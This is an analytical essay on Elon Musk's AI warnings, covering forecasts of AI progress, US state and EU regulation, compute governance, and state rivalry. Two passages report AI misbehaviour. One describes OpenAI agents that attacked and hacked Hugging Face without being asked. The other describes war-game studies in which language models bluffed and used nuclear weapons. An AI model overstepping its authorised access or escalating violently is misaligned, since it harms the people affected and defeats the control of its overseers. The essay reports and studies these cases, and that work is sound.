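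The same article used METR's revised estimates for 2026 to put growth at about ten times a year, a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measure with much longer, more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

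The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), forecast a stricter version of this number, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. Yet the same experts gave artificial general intelligence only an 80% chance of arriving this century, and their median forecast, assuming it does, was 2050. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a demanding definition, a system that outperforms strong professionals in every largely non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The 2050 forecast can't be checked yet, but these forecasters'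 shorter-range errors are a reason to suspect that it is too late.

Even forecasters who expect very rapid progress have moved their predicted dates earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic as very unexpected. All of them now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The one who expected it soonest had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

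Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised a forecast within weeks of making it. In January, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, she expected 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released in February reached about 12 hours, and by March her guess for December was more than 100. The 12-hour estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the newest models.

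METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

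It is much less clear how far the trend applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times the real figure for OpenAI and 41 times that for Google. METR also found weaknesses in the models' judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The experts' error is therefore clearest on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

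### Musk's own forecasts

Musk, by contrast, has a record of overrating the pace of AI. In Austin, he promised self-driving cars by the end of 2019 that would be "at least 100 to 200 percent safer than a person", which presumably means a third to a half as many accidents. When 2019 ended, no company sold such a car. Tesla's system still needed a driver to watch the road, and Waymo, Google's sister company, was carrying a small number of passengers without a driver in the suburbs of Phoenix. Five years later, autonomous vehicles made 0.27% of rideshare trips in the United States.

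Musk had told his audience that self-driving was improving at the same rate as the Go programs, but progress at Go was weak evidence about driving. A Go program can safely play millions of games against itself and learn from each result. A car has to deal with rare situations that no one has written rules for, and a mistake on a real road can kill someone.

His dates for AI smarter than people have also slipped. In July 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In December 2024 he wrote that AI was more and more likely to surpass any individual person by the end of 2025, and that it might surpass all people combined by 2027 or 2028. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the 2025 prediction as missed. That seems right, since models still did worse than people on METR's tests of judgement almost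 a year later. The prediction for 2027 or 2028 is still open.

The same site has settled five forecasts and marked four as missed, which seems to contradict Todd's more favorable view of company leaders. But the site collects the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest. Todd's rule of thumb was that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Musk's driving forecast does much worse than that.

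### Zuckerberg and Brooks

Musk's best-known critic in 2017 was Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. When a viewer asked about Musk's warnings during a live broadcast in July, Zuckerberg called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" negative and "pretty irresponsible", and said AI would soon help to diagnose disease and prevent car accidents. Musk replied on Twitter two days later that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited".

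Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg gave much of an argument. Zuckerberg's examples were narrow AI, which Musk didn't regard as a threat to humanity, and Musk's reply attacked Zuckerberg's competence but didn't address his criticism. Zuckerberg later moved towards Musk's view of the pace of AI. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", and his company was spending heavily to build it.

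The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a better case two months after the broadcast, in his essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. He started from Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. One reason is that people confuse performance with competence. When someone says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee, we assume they can also tell us what a frisbee is and whether it is edible. A program that labels the photograph correctly may be unable to answer either question. Brooks also warned against assuming that exponential growth continues. The memory of a $400 iPod doubled yearly for several years, and at that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. It stopped far short of that because customers had no use for so much. Companies are also slow to replace cars, factories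 and other expensive equipment, however good the new technology is.

Self-driving cars went much as Brooks expected. His point about slow adoption also fits the economy as a whole. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. But the record since 2022 contradicts Brooks's expectations for the models' abilities. Growth in the time horizon could still stop, as growth in the iPod's storage did, but so far it has sped up.

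### Whether vanity explains the error

Musk was therefore broadly right that experts underrated progress, at least from 2022 to 2026 and on tasks with checkable answers. His explanation, that pride in their own intelligence made experts slow to see what was coming, is less convincing. If it were right, people with less of their identity at stake should have done better, but the public did worse, predicting less progress than experts on 71% of the forecasts in LEAP's first three surveys. In the XPT, the AI benchmark results surprised superforecasters more than experts.

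AI researchers as a group do not treat the idea of very capable machines as unthinkable. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those in a recent survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Todd also explains his own forecasting errors without appealing to vanity. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. An improvement that doubles a score from 2% to 4% also doubles a score from 10% to 20%, but he had expected a rise to about 12%. Some experts may well be vain, but ordinary caution about trends explains the same mistakes, including those of people who fear AI as much as Musk does.

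Musk could be right about the pace of AI and still be wrong about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. This is a weak test of judgement about AI, because there were only 38 questions and many were about things like the price of hydrogen. But it gives no support to the idea that the best forecasters fear AI most.

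## Public oversight and rivalry between states

Musk's argument in Austin for a regulator had two stated premises, that nobody would let just anyone build nuclear warheads and that AI is more dangerous than warheads. It also assumes, without saying so, that governments should control a more dangerous technology at least as strictly as a less dangerous one. That assumption is sensible for two kinds of bomb, but less obvious when one of the technologies also helps doctors and programmers, or when controls that work on one would fail on the other.

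Taken at face value, Musk's argument supports a much stricter policy than the one he asked for. Governments ban the private manufacture of warheads rather than supervise it, so by the same reasoning they should ban private work on superintelligence.

The comparison with warheads also covers only superintelligence, but a regulator would have to start with the companies and systems that already exist. Musk had addressed this in a July 2017 speech to US governors, where he argued that a government that waits for AI to do harm will act too late. That argument is better, and it holds even if the nuclear comparison fails. It requires only that some harms from AI could be large and irreversible, and that rules take years to write.

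Musk wanted the regulator to gain "insight" into what developers are building before it began "oversight", meaning rules and their enforcement. This order makes poorly informed rules less likely, but it takes time, and Musk also thought that AI was improving exponentially. If the first step took three years and METR's time horizon kept growing about tenfold a year, the systems governed by the rules could do tasks a thousand times longer than the systems officials first studied could.

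### Counting plutonium and counting chips

Nuclear controls work, to the extent that they do, because bombs need rare material. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough that it can't rule out a bomb. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and enriching uranium takes halls of centrifuges. Inspectors and satellites have a fair chance of finding these facilities. Highly enriched uranium also has few civil uses, so a country that makes it will be expected to explain why. Even with these advantages, the controls have not stopped nine countries from having nuclear weapons.

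AI is much harder to control than nuclear weapons, partly because the same model can help both a hospital and a hacker. A thief can also copy a finished model without training it again, whereas each new warhead needs its own fissile material.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can detect and count the scarce computing hardware behind the strongest AI models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. The data centers that house these chips use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

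California's law on advanced AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 30,000 of them would take about 96 days to reach the threshold. Nobody could train such a model in a backyard, which Musk said in 2023 is also true of making a nuclear bomb.

Counting chips works less well once a model exists, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, so a threshold that covers the most capable models today will miss equally capable ones later. A regulator that counted chips could watch a few large companies for some years. This would give it a good part of the insight Musk wanted, but much weaker control than inspectors have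 over plutonium.

### The laws by late 2026

Several governments have now passed laws on advanced AI, though none has created exactly the body Musk described. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also protects employees who report dangers and gives companies 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It requires them to report such incidents within 72 hours, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, and creates an AI office within the state's financial regulator.

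Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such audits (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

The state laws provide a fair amount of insight, and the Illinois audits should provide the most. METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed, whereas Illinois will require developers to be audited. The laws provide much less oversight, since none of the three makes a developer get permission before releasing a model. Makers of aircraft and drugs, two of Musk's examples, must get permission before they sell a new product. Under SB 53, the developer writes most of the safety rules that California holds it to.

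The European Union comes closest to what Musk asked for. Its AI Act gives the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, authority over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the office has had the power to demand documents, test a model itself, and make a developer reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job or loan applications, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay hardly affects Musk's argument, because most of these systems are narrow AI. A bigger weakness is that the leading developers are American and Chinese, so the AI Office can keep a dangerous model off the EU market but can't stop a company from building it elsewhere.

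The US government has no comparable body. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive on AI rules, and thought it was unlikely to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident.

### Musk's own record

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. He set up his own AI company, xAI, the same month. In August 2024 he backed California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required developers to write safety plans, build in a way to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. Musk called it "a tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill, since governments regulate any product that might endanger the public. His support is more credible because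 the bill would have applied to xAI. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

xAI has been choosier since. In July 2025 it agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it called other parts of the EU's rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation". In December 2025 it sued California over a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, and in 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems. Neither of those laws is about catastrophe, so Musk could oppose both and still want a safety regulator. But a summary of training data is a modest form of insight, and xAI went to court to avoid giving it. His 2026 proposal for reviews between rival laboratories also asks less of the state than he did in Austin.

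### A war between governments

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share what it learned. Three days later Musk posted his tweet about competition over AI and a third world war. *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause* (Gajanan, 2017) also quotes a second tweet, in which Musk said one of the AIs, not a country's leaders, might start the war if it decided that "a preemptive strike is most probable path to victory".

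The two tweets describe different wars. In the first, people decide to fight because they fear what a rival could do with its AI. In the second, a government has given an AI so much control that the AI can start the war. Better safeguards on military software might prevent the second war but would do nothing to prevent the first.

Political scientists have long studied preventive war. A state that expects to become much weaker than its rival may prefer to fight while it can still win, because the rival can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. Suppose a government thinks it has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and expects to keep only 10% of what is at stake once its rival has superintelligence. It gains by attacking now if the damage it would suffer in the war is worth less than 40% of what is at stake. In a war between nuclear powers, the damage could easily exceed the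 value of everything at stake, which is a strong reason to doubt that rivalry over AI would lead to a world war. The danger is greater if leaders believe that a limited attack, such as one on a data centre, would not escalate.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They start from the premise that no major power can safely let a rival be the only state with superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate the others or might lose control of it, and either would be a disaster for them. States therefore have good reason to sabotage any project that gets close. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run,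 and bomb the data centre as a last resort. The paper argues that if every state expects this, none gains by racing ahead.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It recommends that states agree in advance on what would provoke an attack and build large data centres far from cities. It also calls for governments to track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

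But a state has to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, so it must know how close the rival is. Nuclear deterrence doesn't require this, because it threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone would notice. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states often won't know how close their rivals are. Spies can count chips and data centres, but an advance in algorithms may leave no visible trace, and a project can spread its work over many sites. A state may therefore miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and attack a project that was no threat.

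Arnold's objection is serious, though large AI projects employ many people, and rivals can probably learn a good deal from those employees. Better inspection would also help, since a government that can see what its rival is building is less likely to attack on a guess. Even so, *Superintelligence Strategy* hardly refutes Musk's first tweet. It describes a world in which governments routinely prepare to attack one another's AI projects, and its strategy depends on fear to hold them back.

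### An AI that strikes first

Researchers have tested the second tweet, in a limited way, by having language models play national leaders in war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran games among eight fictional countries, all played by the same model. They tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On each of 14 simulated days, a country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no crisis.

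All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. Some produced justifications based on the advantages of striking first, which is the reasoning Musk had described. But nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and behave safely. No sensible government would put that version in charge of anything, and all five models are now long out of date.

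Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of opposing nuclear-armed states. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The two did not have to match, so the models could bluff. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76% a side threatened a full strategic attack, though such attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave way to its opponent, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline.

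These results count against the hope that better models will automatically be more cautious with nuclear weapons. But they aren't a measure of how often a real system would start a war. There were only twenty-one games, the crises were severe by design, and a model that treats a game as fiction may play more boldly than it would advise a president to act. Payne's models also had full command, which no nuclear power is known to have given an AI. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

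On 15 September 2026, Musk told an audience that it would be terrible if AI could control military systems and launch nuclear weapons, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *马斯克警告：AI控制军事系统发射核弹风险“太糟糕”* (2026). When someone objected that these systems have no connection to the internet, Musk answered that they still seem to get software updates from time to time. He had a point, because the Stuxnet worm, which investigators found in 2010, had reached Iran's uranium centrifuges even though the plant's control systems were offline. But getting past the people and codes that control a launch would be much harder than damaging centrifuges. His remark also changes the comparison he made in Austin, because it makes the danger of AI depend partly on nuclear weapons.

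### The call to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about that summer. Second, in what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Little damage resulted, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such an attack would be disastrous, but far less so than a nuclear war.

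The first step of his plan is similar to Musk's "insight". Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help because competition law restricts such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

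*Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Musk agreed with Amodei within hours. Musk said "Dario is right", which Bates (2026) quoted in a headline. He also replied to his own 2014 tweet about AI and nuclear weapons, pointing out that it was 12 years old, according to *马斯克再次提醒：AI比核武器更危险* (2026), from the Chinese service of Russia's state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to admit outside evaluators too, but Musk's statement did not commit xAI to anything.

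President Trump rejected the idea the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, quotes him telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins", which is close to what Putin had said nine years earlier. On 14 September Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said only China was happy about it. He added in the same post that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Trump says calls for more control on AI are a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). His reaction supports part of Musk's first tweet, because rivalry between states was already a reason to refuse oversight, but it is not evidence that the rivalry will end in war.

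Trump's objection is strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could take this time without giving up the American lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply to Amodei's follow-up essay of November, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown. If Lifland is right about the time needed, a domestic regulator like the one Musk proposed would not be enough.

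Musk had sounded more resigned that summer. In July, IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) reported that he accepted a 20% chance of annihilation by AI while looking forward to economic abundance. He had given no such number in Austin. The 20% figure is about 36 times the nuclear experts' median estimate for extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100, and would easily justify "far more dangerous" if it were right. Two days later, IBTimes UK's *'No Way to Stop It'* (2026) reported in its headline that he predicted human extinction by 2036, but in its summary only that he predicted humanity would be powerless.

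In August Musk argued that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, an argument that Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, found impossible to follow. The general idea is familiar, though. A company may want everyone to slow down and still race as long as its competitors do, and Musk called for a regulator in 2017 partly for this reason. But Trump reasons about China in the same way, and if every company and country waits for the others to slow down, nobody does. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that by October Musk was describing a future in which humanity might count as a success for having spread superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still had concerns about safety.
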